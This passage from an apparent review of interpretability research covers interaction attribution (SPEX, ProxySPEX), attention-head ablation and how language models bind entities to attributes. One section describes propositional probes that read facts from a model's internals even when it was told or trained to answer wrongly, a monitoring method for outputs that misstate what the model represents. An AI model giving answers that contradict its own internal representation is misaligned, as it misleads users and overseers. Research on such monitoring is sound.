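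But the count includes only the interactions SPEX found, and SPEX can only find those that stand out in their sums. As reviews grew from 8–15 words to over 1,000, the average number of coefficients fell from 370 to 82, and R² fell from 1.00 to 0.71. The data don't show whether the model responds more simply to long texts or SPEX misses more of what the model does.

The evidence for the hierarchy assumption is narrower. Butler and colleagues tested it on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They used DistilBERT and CLIP, which matches images with captions; neither model generates text. They ran SPEX until R² exceeded 0.9, took the token sets with the largest coefficients, and removed one token at a time from each set. In every case, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among those with the largest coefficients.

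That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because single tokens pass automatically if the mean is on the list. A list of 100 coefficients made up of the mean, 59 single tokens and 40 pairs would score exactly 80% even if each pair had only one of its two tokens on the list. A stricter measure in the appendix counts a set only if all its subsets are on the list. This measure fell as the list grew longer, but Butler and colleagues still consider it strong support for hierarchy.

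ProxySPEX's good R² on HotpotQA and DROP is indirect evidence that hierarchy also holds for a generative model, since the trees would fit less well without it. The trees may still have missed some non-hierarchical interactions. An analyst who suspects one, such as a password that works only when all its parts are present, should test those tokens directly.

### Many lists of interactions fit the same outputs

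Another group of researchers describes models with AND and OR interactions. An AND term counts when all its tokens are visible, like a Möbius term, and an OR term counts when at least one of its tokens is visible. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, extract such terms from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to study fine-tuning. They call the terms the model's primitive inference patterns, partly because together they predict the output on every masked version of the input. They report that an input typically has 50 to 150 terms.

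Möbius terms alone can reproduce any function of the masks, including one that assigns a random number to each mask, so predicting every masked output exactly is no evidence about how the model works. Only the small number of terms needed for the match is informative.

When a list can include both AND and OR terms, more than one list can match the same outputs. One list for "never fails" has −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and 5 for both together. Another has −1 if at least one of the words is visible, a further −1 if "fails" is visible, and 4 if both are. Each list has three terms and reproduces all four outputs, but in the second, "never" has no effect of its own. The masked outputs can't show which list is closer to what the model computes (the problem of identifiability), so they don't justify calling either one the model's inference pattern.

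Zhang and colleagues also check whether a second model with a different architecture has the same interaction with the same sign. In most cases, among the interactions that survived fine-tuning, those that passed this check made up more than half of the total strength, while almost none of the removed interactions passed. This suggests that the surviving interactions reflect something in the text or the task, but it doesn't establish that either model computes them as separate units.

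### Agreement with human annotations

HotpotQA marks the sentences that a person needs to answer each question. Kang and colleagues measured what share of the sentences in each method's ten strongest interactions were marked. SPEX did better than the enumerating methods with every number of masks they tried. In one passage of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-sentence interaction was exactly the three marked sentences.

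This result is about plausibility, because the annotations record what people need to answer, while a model could answer from memory or from a single informative sentence. The measure also gives a perfect score to a list of ten single-sentence effects if the annotators marked all ten sentences, so a good score doesn't show that a method found the right combinations.

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses a similar test, with the same limitation, for a method that derives pair scores from AttnLRP. The test, run on eight Gemma 3 models, measures how highly the method ranks token pairs that people had marked as belonging together.

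### Testing one interaction with new words

An experiment with a modified trolley problem comes closer to testing whether a reported interaction is real. In the prompt, a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences, together with "pulling" and "lever", jointly pushed the model strongly towards the wrong answer, perhaps because these words evoke the familiar version of the puzzle.

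*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), an overview of this research, reports a follow-up with synonyms. Replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" hardly changed the answers, but replacing all four words nearly eliminated the errors. This is better evidence than R² because the researchers used natural words instead of masks and changed only the words that SPEX had identified.

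It doesn't quite establish a four-way interaction, because the overview gives no result for replacing only "pulling" and "lever", and those two words might account for the whole improvement. To check, someone could run all 16 versions of the prompt, with each of the four words either kept or replaced by a synonym, and calculate the interaction from the outputs. The same check works for any small interaction on a surrogate's list. A pair needs 4 runs and a triple needs 8, which is very few compared with the thousands of runs that produced the list.

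### Interactions and syntax

Interactions can also answer questions about a model's general habits. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, asked whether words that are grammatically connected interact more strongly. They studied GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in masked tokens, on sentences from Wikipedia. For each pair of tokens, they compared the model's output on the full sentence with its outputs after replacing either token, or both, with a padding token:

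$$\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(x_{\setminus a})-f(x_{\setminus b})+f(x_{\setminus a,b})\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}.$$

They call this a Shapley–Taylor index, but it uses only the context in which all the other tokens are visible. The output is a vector of probabilities, and taking its length removes the sign, so the measure can't distinguish words that reinforce each other from words that repeat each other.

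Distance is a confounder because grammatically connected words tend to be close together, and in both models interactions were weaker when the two tokens were further apart and when they were further from the predicted token. Singhvi and colleagues therefore compared only pairs with the same distance between them and the same distance to the predicted token. Within each of these groups, they correlated the strength of the interaction with the number of grammatical links between the two words.

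Every statistically significant correlation was negative, so fewer links went with stronger interactions. The effect was larger in BERT, especially for words far apart. The published results leave out groups without a significant correlation, which may make the pattern look more consistent than it is. Controlling for distance also leaves other differences between the pairs. A verb and its object, for example, are usually related in meaning as well as in grammar, and either relation could make them interact.

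Singhvi and colleagues found a similar pattern for fixed expressions such as "break a leg", whose meaning doesn't follow from the individual words. In BERT, tokens within an expression interacted more than average at all distances. In GPT-2, they did so only when they were further apart and further from the predicted word. In a multilingual model, however, pieces of a single word interacted less than other neighbouring tokens, probably because the rest of the word already reveals the missing piece, so masking it removes little information.

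### Interactions between attention heads

The same mathematics applies when the pieces are parts of the network. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX on the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taking three layers (96 heads) at a time. They switched off random subsets of heads by setting their outputs to zero and scaling up the remaining heads' outputs to compensate, then measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Each of the 5,000 subsets took about 1.7 seconds on one GPU, so each group of three layers took about two and a half hours.

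They then used the surrogate to choose which heads to remove and tested the reduced model on the remaining 111 questions. ProxySPEX's choices preserved accuracy better than those of an additive surrogate or the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. This was true for all three groups of layers and all the sizes tested. They did not use the test questions to choose the heads, so the result is fair evidence that the interactions helped to predict which heads the model could do without.

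The Fourier coefficients also suggested that interactions between heads matter more in later layers. In the first three layers, the heads' effects on accuracy were mostly additive. In the last three, interactions accounted for much more of the variance, mainly interactions between heads in the same layer.

This trend is based on nine of the model's 32 layers and one school subject. Accuracy also has a floor, because guessing among four options gives about 25%. If removing either of two heads already reduces the model to guessing, removing both can't make it much worse, and the calculation will show an interaction even if the heads have unrelated functions. Repeating the analysis with the log-probability of the correct answer would show how much of the trend comes from that floor. Even then, a joint effect would only identify heads that the answers depend on together. Finding out what information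 passes between them requires intervening on the values they compute.

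## Testing how a model ties entities to attributes

The sentences "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam" contain the same words. To tell them apart, a model has to keep track of which food goes with which person, as well as which names and foods occur. Psychologists call this the binding problem. Because the pairing is new in every prompt, the model can't have learned it in training and has to represent it in the values it computes as it reads.

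According to *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), the features of one object must act as a unit and stay separate from the features of other objects. This separation can't depend only on what the features are, because a network must handle combinations it has never seen. So something besides the content of "Ann" and "pie" must mark them as belonging together. Binding studies try to find that mark and change it.

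### The steps of an interchange intervention

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, typically has six steps:

1. Choose two prompts. The target might be "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" (answer: Ann), and the source "Sue loves pie, Tom loves jam. Who loves pie?" (answer: Sue).
2. Choose the value to copy, such as the residual stream at the last position in one middle layer.
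3. Decide which other values to freeze, meaning to hold at what they were in the ordinary run on the target.
4. Write down the answer that each hypothesis predicts.
5. Run the model on the source and store the value. Then run it on the target, overwrite the value there, and let the model recompute everything that isn't frozen.
6. Repeat this with many pairs of prompts and report how often the model gives each predicted answer.

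For this pair of prompts, the predictions might be:

| What the copied value contains | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The name that the model has already retrieved | Sue |
| A pointer to the first person in the list | Pete |
| Nothing that the answer depends on | Ann |

"Pete" would be the most informative result because it is the wrong answer to both prompts, so the model can't simply have copied it from the source. "Ann" would be ambiguous because both questions ask about pie, so a pointer to whoever loves pie would also produce it.

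Later positions take information from earlier ones, so if a researcher replaces the vector at "jam", the vectors at "Ann" and the first "pie" will change too unless the researcher freezes them. Freezing them limits the experiment to the information that positions in the question take directly from "jam", instead of testing every effect of the replacement. But freezing can also combine values that no single prompt would produce, which makes the validity condition harder to meet.

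### Binding IDs

Researchers were already using interchange interventions by 2020. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) applied them to binding in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, and most later work on binding builds on that paper. In their main prompts, they stated, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They used LLaMA-30b for most of their experiments.

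Their hypothesis is that the model gives each pair an abstract label, the binding ID, and stores it with both members of the pair. The vectors at "Alice" and "France" contain label 0, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" contain label 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's label. The labels are the same whatever the names and countries are. This hypothesis makes two predictions:

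- **Factorizability:** The vector at a country contains only the country and its label, as far as the answer is concerned. If a researcher replaces the vector at "France" with the vector at "Spain" from another prompt where Spain also came first, the model should answer that Alice lives in Madrid. Its answer about Bob should stay the same.
- **Position independence:** The model searches by label and not by where a vector stands in the text. If the vectors at "Alice" and "Bob" trade places, the answers should stay the same.

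Feng and Steinhardt tested factorizability by copying the vectors at a name, a country or both, in all layers at once, with the later parts of the context frozen. They also copied the vectors at the token after each name, because they found that it contained binding information too. The model's average log-probabilities shifted as predicted. When they replaced both members of a pair, the model favored the new country's capital for questions about the new name and had no clear preference for questions about the old name.

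LLaMA applies position information anew at every attention step, so researchers can make a vector the model has already computed appear to be elsewhere in the text. They used this to test position independence. When they moved the two names past each other step by step, the answers barely changed, even when the names had fully traded places. Moving the countries had a small effect. A country became somewhat more probable the later it appeared to be in the text, whichever person the question was about.

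Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias unrelated to binding. Their accuracy measure corrects for it by subtracting the median log-probability of first-listed or second-listed countries before comparing the two. This seems fair because the correction doesn't use the correct answers.

### Swapping the labels alone

Copying a whole vector moves the country and its label together. To change only the label, Feng and Steinhardt assumed that the model simply adds the two:

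$$\Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k),\qquad \Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k).$$

Here $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ is the vector at attribute $a$ in pair $k$, $f_A(a)$ is the part that represents the attribute itself, and $b_A(k)$ is the label. The second equation says the same for an entity $e$. The labels can't be observed separately, but their difference can be estimated from many prompts:

$$\Delta_A=b_A(1)-b_A(0)\approx\text{mean}(Z_{A_1})-\text{mean}(Z_{A_0}),$$

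where $Z_{A_0}$ and $Z_{A_1}$ are the vectors at the first and second country. With 500 samples, the countries themselves average out. Adding $\Delta_A$ to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap their labels. The same procedure works for names.

The table shows how often LLaMA-30b's answers matched the original pairing:

| Change | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
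|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Country labels swapped | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Name labels swapped | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both swapped | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length, countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors of the same length, names | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors of the same length, both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The added vectors reduced accuracy to almost zero, so the model was answering according to the opposite pairing. If they had merely damaged the model's information, accuracy would have fallen only to about 0.5, the score for guessing, because the measure compares only the two countries in the prompt. Swapping both sets of labels made them match again, and accuracy recovered, which is also hard to explain by damage.

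The random vectors are a limited control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction hardly overlaps with anything the model uses. They show that the size of the change doesn't explain the effect, but they don't show how other meaningful directions would behave.

The labels also seem to work across different kinds of text. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the labels with differences estimated from the same task or from others. Accuracy was 0.88 with differences from the original task, 0.87 from sentences that listed all the names before all the countries, 0.80 from sentences about food and 0.71 from sentences about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 0.31, about the same as guessing. Mixtures of label vectors also worked as labels, but the model confused pairs whose labels were close together.

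### What the label experiments assume

Feng and Steinhardt argue that only the binding-ID mechanism is consistent with factorizability and position independence, though they call the argument informal. They define the mechanism mostly by how replacing and moving vectors affects the model's answers, so any computation that produces the same effects counts as binding IDs. The argument therefore doesn't establish what the IDs encode or how the model compares them.

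Because the later activations were frozen, the experiments show how the model uses the stored labels, not how it creates them. The contexts were short templates, mostly with one-token names and attributes. When the attributes were one-sentence biographies, replacing the first token of a biography didn't transfer the attribute, because the information was spread over many tokens.

Estimating labels by averaging also assumes that the labels are simple directions in the vector space. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which studies prompts where two boxes swap contents, warns that these estimates may understate a mechanism that is nonlinear or spread over several subspaces.

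Feng and Steinhardt found a different mechanism in one multiple-choice task. They gave Tulu-13b, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, a question with the options listed first. In the target prompt, C meant "Negative" and A meant "Positive", and the source prompt had the letters the other way round. They copied only the vectors at the end of each option word and the space after it from the source into the target. If the model used binding IDs, this should change nothing, because the words and their order are the same in both prompts. But the model switched almost completely to the source's pairing. The copied vectors must therefore have contained the letter itself, a mechanism they call direct binding.

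In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch and found that a model can also answer correctly without abstract labels. In one task, the networks completed patterns such as ABA. When every token always had the same role in training, the networks still answered ordinary test prompts almost perfectly, but swapping the internal representation of the role almost never changed the answer. When any token could have any role, the swap changed the answer 98% of the time. In a binding task, the same restriction on the training data lowered the success rate of label swaps from 100% to 44%.

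Li and Webb also trained a plain MLP, a network without attention, on the binding task, and label swaps still succeeded 100% of the time. A successful swap therefore isn't evidence that attention matches the labels, which has to be tested with experiments on the search itself.

### The label as a place in the list

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, suggest that a binding ID encodes the pair's place in the list. Their prompts listed seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", followed by a question about what one box contained. They took the vectors at the box's name in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the vectors lined up along one direction in the order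 the boxes had appeared.

This is decoding evidence, but Dai and colleagues also intervened by pushing the vector for the first box along that direction in equal steps. In one example, the answer changed from "coffee" to "stone", then "map" twice, then "string", "watch" and "meat". These are the contents of later boxes in the right order, with one box skipped. The near match between steps and boxes is partly due to the step size the researchers chose, but that choice doesn't explain the order of the answers.

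To check whether the direction encoded token position instead of order, Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which moves every box to a later token position without changing its place in the list. The value along the direction was almost uncorrelated with the length of the filler and strongly correlated with the order. It also tracked order in texts that mentioned objects and boxes without putting any object in any box. These checks, which all used decoding, suggest that the direction encodes order whether or not there is anything to bind.

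This is consistent with position independence. Feng and Steinhardt moved vectors to new apparent positions after the model had computed them. If the model records "second in the list" in a vector as it reads the text, the vector keeps that record after the move. Position independence therefore rules out a search by current token position, but not a search by a stored record of the original order. In a list with one attribute per entity, the order and the binding ID always match, so these prompts can't distinguish the two.

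Dai and colleagues examined only vectors in the question and inferred the effect on binding IDs from the model's answers, so they don't show how the model labels the list or how it uses the label to find an answer. Models can also search by things other than order. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for separate directions in attention for an entity's order and for the word that the question names.

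*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) extends the order index to a grid with one coordinate for the entity and one for the relation. For example, Ann's food and Ann's job would be in different cells of the same row. Regression could decode the coordinates using two to five dimensions of the middle-layer vectors. Changing the vectors along those dimensions switched the predicted attribute at the boundaries between cells.

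### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model gets from such labels to an answer. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must then answer what Bob or Carla believes a container holds.

They propose that the model uses a mechanism called a lookback. The model makes two copies of a label. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier token beside some useful information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later token that will need the payload. An attention head then matches the copies. Its weight from the later position $t$ to the earlier position $s$ is

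$$\alpha_{t\to s}\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where the head computes the query $q_t$ from the pointer and the key $k_s$ from the address, and $d_k$ is their dimension. When the two match, the weight is high and the head copies the payload.

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers the question with two lookbacks in a row. It first uses the labels for "Carla" and "cup" to find the label of the drink, "second". It then uses that label as a pointer to the word "coffee".

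The evidence comes from interventions. In one experiment, the target question was about Carla's cup, so the right answer was "coffee". The source story had the characters and containers in the opposite order and new drinks, so that Carla came first and her cup held tea. The researchers copied the vector at the final colon, where Prakash and colleagues expected first the pointer and later the answer. They also ran experiments on earlier tokens, with these results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct:

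| Vectors replaced | Layers | New answer | What the vectors should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final colon | 34–52 | beer | Pointer to the first drink |
| Final colon | after 56 | tea | The retrieved word |
| The two drinks | 33–38 | beer | Addresses and the drinks' own labels |
| Characters and containers, with the drinks frozen | 20–34 | beer | The original labels |

The answer "beer" in the first row is notable because it is wrong in the target and doesn't occur in the source. The last row tests a prediction that involves freezing. If the labels of the characters and containers change and everything else can adjust, the addresses and pointers change together and still match, so the answer should stay the same. If the vectors at the drinks are frozen, the pointers change but the addresses don't, so the model should pick the other drink. The answer switched only when those vectors were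 frozen, as predicted.

Prakash and colleagues found a similar lookback when the story says that one character can see what the other does. They tried to change the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink by copying vectors from a story in which the character could see. Between layers 24 and 31, copying only the vectors for the sentence about visibility had no effect, nor did copying only those for the question and answer tokens. Copying both sets changed the answer, which suggests that the two places have to contain matching copies of something.

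These experiments are better evidence for a mechanism than a label swap because they test predictions of particular answers at particular layers. But each used only 80 stories, all of which the model had answered correctly. Each story also contained only two drinks, so any change that made the model switch from "coffee" to the other drink would produce "beer", whether or not it involved a pointer to the first drink. A third character and drink would make the test stricter. Prakash and colleagues also report results for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

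Lookbacks would let a model leave the details of a text where they are until it needs them to answer a question. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports something similar for boxes whose contents change. The models tended to gather the relevant context for the box they were asked about and did not keep a full, updated record of every box.

### Reading statements from the model's internals

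If bound tokens have similar labels, a researcher should be able to read the facts as the model represents them, without prompting it for an answer. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a tool to do this for Tulu-2-13b. Simple classifiers first detect names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. The tool then assigns each attribute to the name with the most similar label, which produces statements such as "Greg is a nurse".

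To measure similarity, the researchers had to find the subspace that contains the labels. They started with two pairs and moved the labels of both to their midpoint, which left the model guessing. They then shifted the names' vectors in a direction $x$ and the attributes' vectors in a direction $y$, with opposite signs for the two pairs. Let $F(x,y)$ be the average probability of the correct answers. It starts at 0.5 and should rise only if $x$ and $y$ together restore the match. The matrix of second derivatives

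$$H=\nabla_x\nabla_y F(x,y)$$

therefore shows which directions work in combination. A singular value decomposition, $H=USV^\top$, ranks these directions by strength, and the researchers kept the top 50 of 5,120. The similarity of the vectors at tokens $s$ and $t$ is then

$$d(Z_s,Z_t)=Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t,$$

with only the top 50 directions included.

They checked the subspace with interchange interventions. In prompts with three people, swapping only the parts of two names' vectors that lie in the subspace made the model swap those people's attributes. This also worked for the third person, although the subspace came from prompts with two people. Swapping the parts in random subspaces did not have this effect. A subspace found by a trained search, a method with its own pitfalls, worked for the first two people but not for swapping the second and third.

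The statements themselves are decoded. Feng and colleagues scored them with the Jaccard index, the number of correct statements found divided by the number of statements that appear in either the tool's list or the correct one:

| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| The stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
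| Short stories after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The probes got all six statements right for only 55% of the English stories and 26% of the Spanish ones. Still, pairing the attributes with a random subspace gave a Jaccard index of only about 0.3 on all the texts tested, so most of the probes' performance comes from the label subspace.

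Feng and colleagues conclude that the model can represent a text faithfully while answering questions about it wrongly. The decoding results show that the correct pairings are still available inside the model. But the interventions used simple template prompts, so they don't show whether the wrong answers also depend on these labels. Telling the model to answer the opposite is also a fairly easy case, because it has to work out the right answer first. The model trained to give wrong answers is a better test.

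Interventions could work even when the labels were hard to read. In a prompt with three people, exchanging the labels of the second and third worked, but the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the two. The researchers suspect that the 50 directions include some unrelated to binding or leave out some that are related to it.

### Whether an object has a vector of its own

A model that binds "green" and "big" to "phone" may not have built a single representation of a big green phone. *Language models can associate objects with their features without forming integrated representations* (2025) tested this with inputs that describe a small orange table and a big green phone, followed by a question about the phone's colour. The model could gather all the phone's features into the vector at one token, or it could leave each feature where it is and fetch the one needed for the answer.

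The study's interventions showed that a few attention heads in the upper layers locate the requested kind of feature and copy it. These heads were both necessary and sufficient for the task, which suggests that the model fetches the feature rather than relying on an integrated representation of the phone.

That doesn't rule out such a representation elsewhere in the network, since it could exist without affecting the answer. It also doesn't show how the heads tell the phone's colour from the table's. They might use binding IDs, where "phone", "green" and "big" share a label while their contents stay in separate places. Researchers could test this by swapping only the labels on "phone" and "table" and asking about both colour and size. If all of an object's features share one label, a single swap should change both answers. If each kind of feature has its own label, it might be possible to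 swap the colours without changing the sizes.

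## Telling rival binding mechanisms apart

In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the person who loves pie is also the second person and the last one mentioned. A correct answer to "Who loves pie?" doesn't show which of these facts the model used. To find out, researchers build pairs of prompts on which each possible mechanism leads to a different answer, then copy a vector from the model's run on one prompt into its run on the other.

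### Four clauses with four possible answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare three hypotheses about what the vector at the last position contains just before the model retrieves the answer. In the positional mechanism, it contains the right clause's place in the list, such as "second". In the lexical mechanism, it contains the word named in the question, and the model uses it to find the clause with that word. In the reflexive mechanism, it contains a pointer to the answer word itself, and the model still has to use the pointer to find that word in the text.

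Their example uses these two prompts:

| Place | Target prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

The researchers copy the vector at the last position of the source into the last position of the target. Each hypothesis now predicts a different answer:

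| What the copied vector contains | What the model finds in the target | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Second clause" (positional) | Joe's clause | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | Ann's clause | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | The word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that the answer depends on | Tim's clause | tea |

The order of the clauses is essential because if Ann came first in both the source and the target, the positional and lexical mechanisms would both predict "ale". Here the three hypotheses predict places 2, 1 and 3 in the target, and place 4 corresponds to no effect. If two of these numbers match for a pair of prompts, that pair can't distinguish between those two hypotheses.

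A left-to-right model may need the indirect reflexive mechanism to answer questions such as "Who loves tea?". The model computes the vector at "Tim" before it processes "tea", so that vector can't contain "tea", and the model can't later find Tim by searching for a vector that does. But the vector at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim". The model can copy this pointer from the earlier "tea" to the "tea" in the question, and then to the last position.

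Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route by blocking attention. When the answer came first in its clause, they blocked attention from the question word to its earlier copy and to the token after that copy, and accuracy fell to 6%. When the lexical mechanism was available, they blocked attention from the question word to all the listed entities, and accuracy was still 90%. This fits the hypothesis, since the lexical mechanism needs only the question word.

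### Position in a list of twenty

The main experiments used lists of 20 clauses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks. One was about objects in boxes and the other about musicians, their genres and instruments. Only Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten tasks.

For each model, they intervened at the last layer before the copied vector began to transfer the source's finished answer. When they intervened one layer later, the model usually gave the source's answer regardless of what the target contained.

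When the copied vector came from a question about the first or last clause, the model almost always answered from the clause in the same position in the target. For middle clauses, it did so only about 20% of the time. The lexical or reflexive mechanism predicted many of the other answers. The reflexive mechanism contributed most when the answer was the first entity in its clause, and the lexical mechanism contributed most when the answer was the last.

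The 20% figure understates the role of position because it counts only exact matches. Some answers matched none of the three predictions, and most of these came from clauses near the one the positional mechanism selects. The model seems to store something like "around ninth" in the vector, which still narrows down the answer.

Longer lists also contain more tokens, so text length might explain the blur. To check this, the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-clause list, using sentences that mention no entities. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of entities matters more than the amount of text.

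These experiments show which mechanism determines the model's answer when the three point to different entities. In an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same answer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism and one of the others point to the same entity, the model consistently chose that entity. A weak positional signal in the middle of a list therefore doesn't mean that the model will answer wrongly there.

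### A formula for the mixture

To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues give each clause $i$ a score:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve $\mathcal N$ centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring clauses. Its width depends on the place:

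$$\sigma(i_P)=\alpha\Big(\frac{i_P}{n}\Big)^2+\beta\,\frac{i_P}{n}+\gamma,$$

where $n$ is the number of clauses. The other two terms each raise the score of a single clause. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose that in the four-clause example the positional term adds 1 to the second clause, 0.6 to each of its neighbours and 0.1 to the fourth. If the lexical term adds 2 to the first clause and the reflexive term adds 1 to the third, the scores are 2.6, 1, 1.6 and 0.1. The predicted probabilities are 61% for "ale", 12% for "jam", 22% for "pie" and 5% for "tea". "Jam" comes third, although the positional term adds the most to its score, because "ale" and "pie" each get 0.6 from the positional term on top of what the lexical and reflexive terms add.

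The researchers fitted the formula to the results of 1.2 million interventions, 150 for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three places. They measured how closely the predicted distribution $q$ matched the model's distribution $p$ with the Jensen–Shannon similarity,

$$\text{JSS}=1-\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}-\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2},$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The scores for Gemma-2-2B on the music task depend on where in its clause the answer stands:

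| Version of the formula | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Positional term without the blur | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred positional term only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| All probability on the exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
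| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. A formula that puts all the probability on the exact place, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the prevailing view, averages only 0.44, less than the 0.50 for a uniform guess. This measure heavily penalises a confident prediction of a single clause when the model spreads its probability, which puts the positional account at a disadvantage. With the blur, the positional term alone averages 0.76. More than half of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 therefore comes from treating position as imprecise, and the rest comes from the other two mechanisms.

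The removals are informative because their results match the earlier argument about word order. When the answer comes first in its clause, the formula needs the reflexive term and hardly needs the lexical one. When the answer comes last, the reverse is true.

### What 95% agreement means

A similarity of 0.95 doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of the model's answers. If the model divides its probability equally between two clauses and the formula predicts 75% and 25%, the similarity is still 0.95.

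The formula also has 44 numbers to fit: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, the positional weight and three numbers for the width. This isn't many for 5,600 training distributions, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues computed the scores on held-out combinations. These combinations come from the same task and the same 20 places, so they test whether the formula can fill gaps in the data, not whether the fitted weights work for another task or a longer list. When the researchers refitted the formula for a second task and for Qwen2.5-7B, it scored between 0.92 and 0.95.

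Each distribution in the data is an average over 150 interventions, so it can't show whether the model combines the mechanisms within a single run. The average would be half "jam" and half "ale" if the model combined them and gave both words equal probability every time, but also if it confidently chose "jam" on 75 prompts and "ale" on the other 75. The distributions from individual interventions would distinguish these cases.

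The probabilities also come from a softmax over only the candidate answers in the list, so a model that gave most of its probability to an unrelated word could still match the formula perfectly.

The formula also simplifies by adding the terms as if they didn't affect each other. The measured lexical signal was stronger when it selected a clause near the one the positional signal selected, and weaker near the one the reflexive signal selected. The formula fits well without a term for these interactions, so they probably contribute little to the average distribution.

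The most important limitation is that the intervention replaces the whole vector at the last position, so it replaces any positional, lexical and reflexive information together. The removals in the table delete terms from a formula and don't change the network. They show that the formula needs three terms to fit the data, but not that the network has three separable parts.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* comes closer to separating the parts. Its method compares an attention head's queries $q$, computed at the last position, with its keys $k$, computed at the box labels in a list of nine objects and boxes. To find the directions that represent order, it calculates

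$$\Delta C=\mathbb E[qk^\top\mid\text{same place}]-\mathbb E[qk^\top\mid\text{different place}]$$

and keeps the strongest directions of the result. A similar contrast that changes the object in the question gives the lexical directions. Order took up two or three dimensions and lexical identity nine or ten.

Swapping two boxes' values along either set of directions moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other. Swapping along both sets moved most of it, while swapping along random directions had a negligible effect. This is better evidence for two separate signals than whole-vector patching provides. But the experiment covered only a few heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and it measured where those heads attend rather than what the model answers. It also left part of the attention scores unexplained.

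### A pointer or the answer itself

In the four-clause design, "pie" is both the reflexive prediction and the correct answer to the source prompt. If the model has already retrieved "pie" when the researchers copy the vector, it will give that answer without using any pointer.

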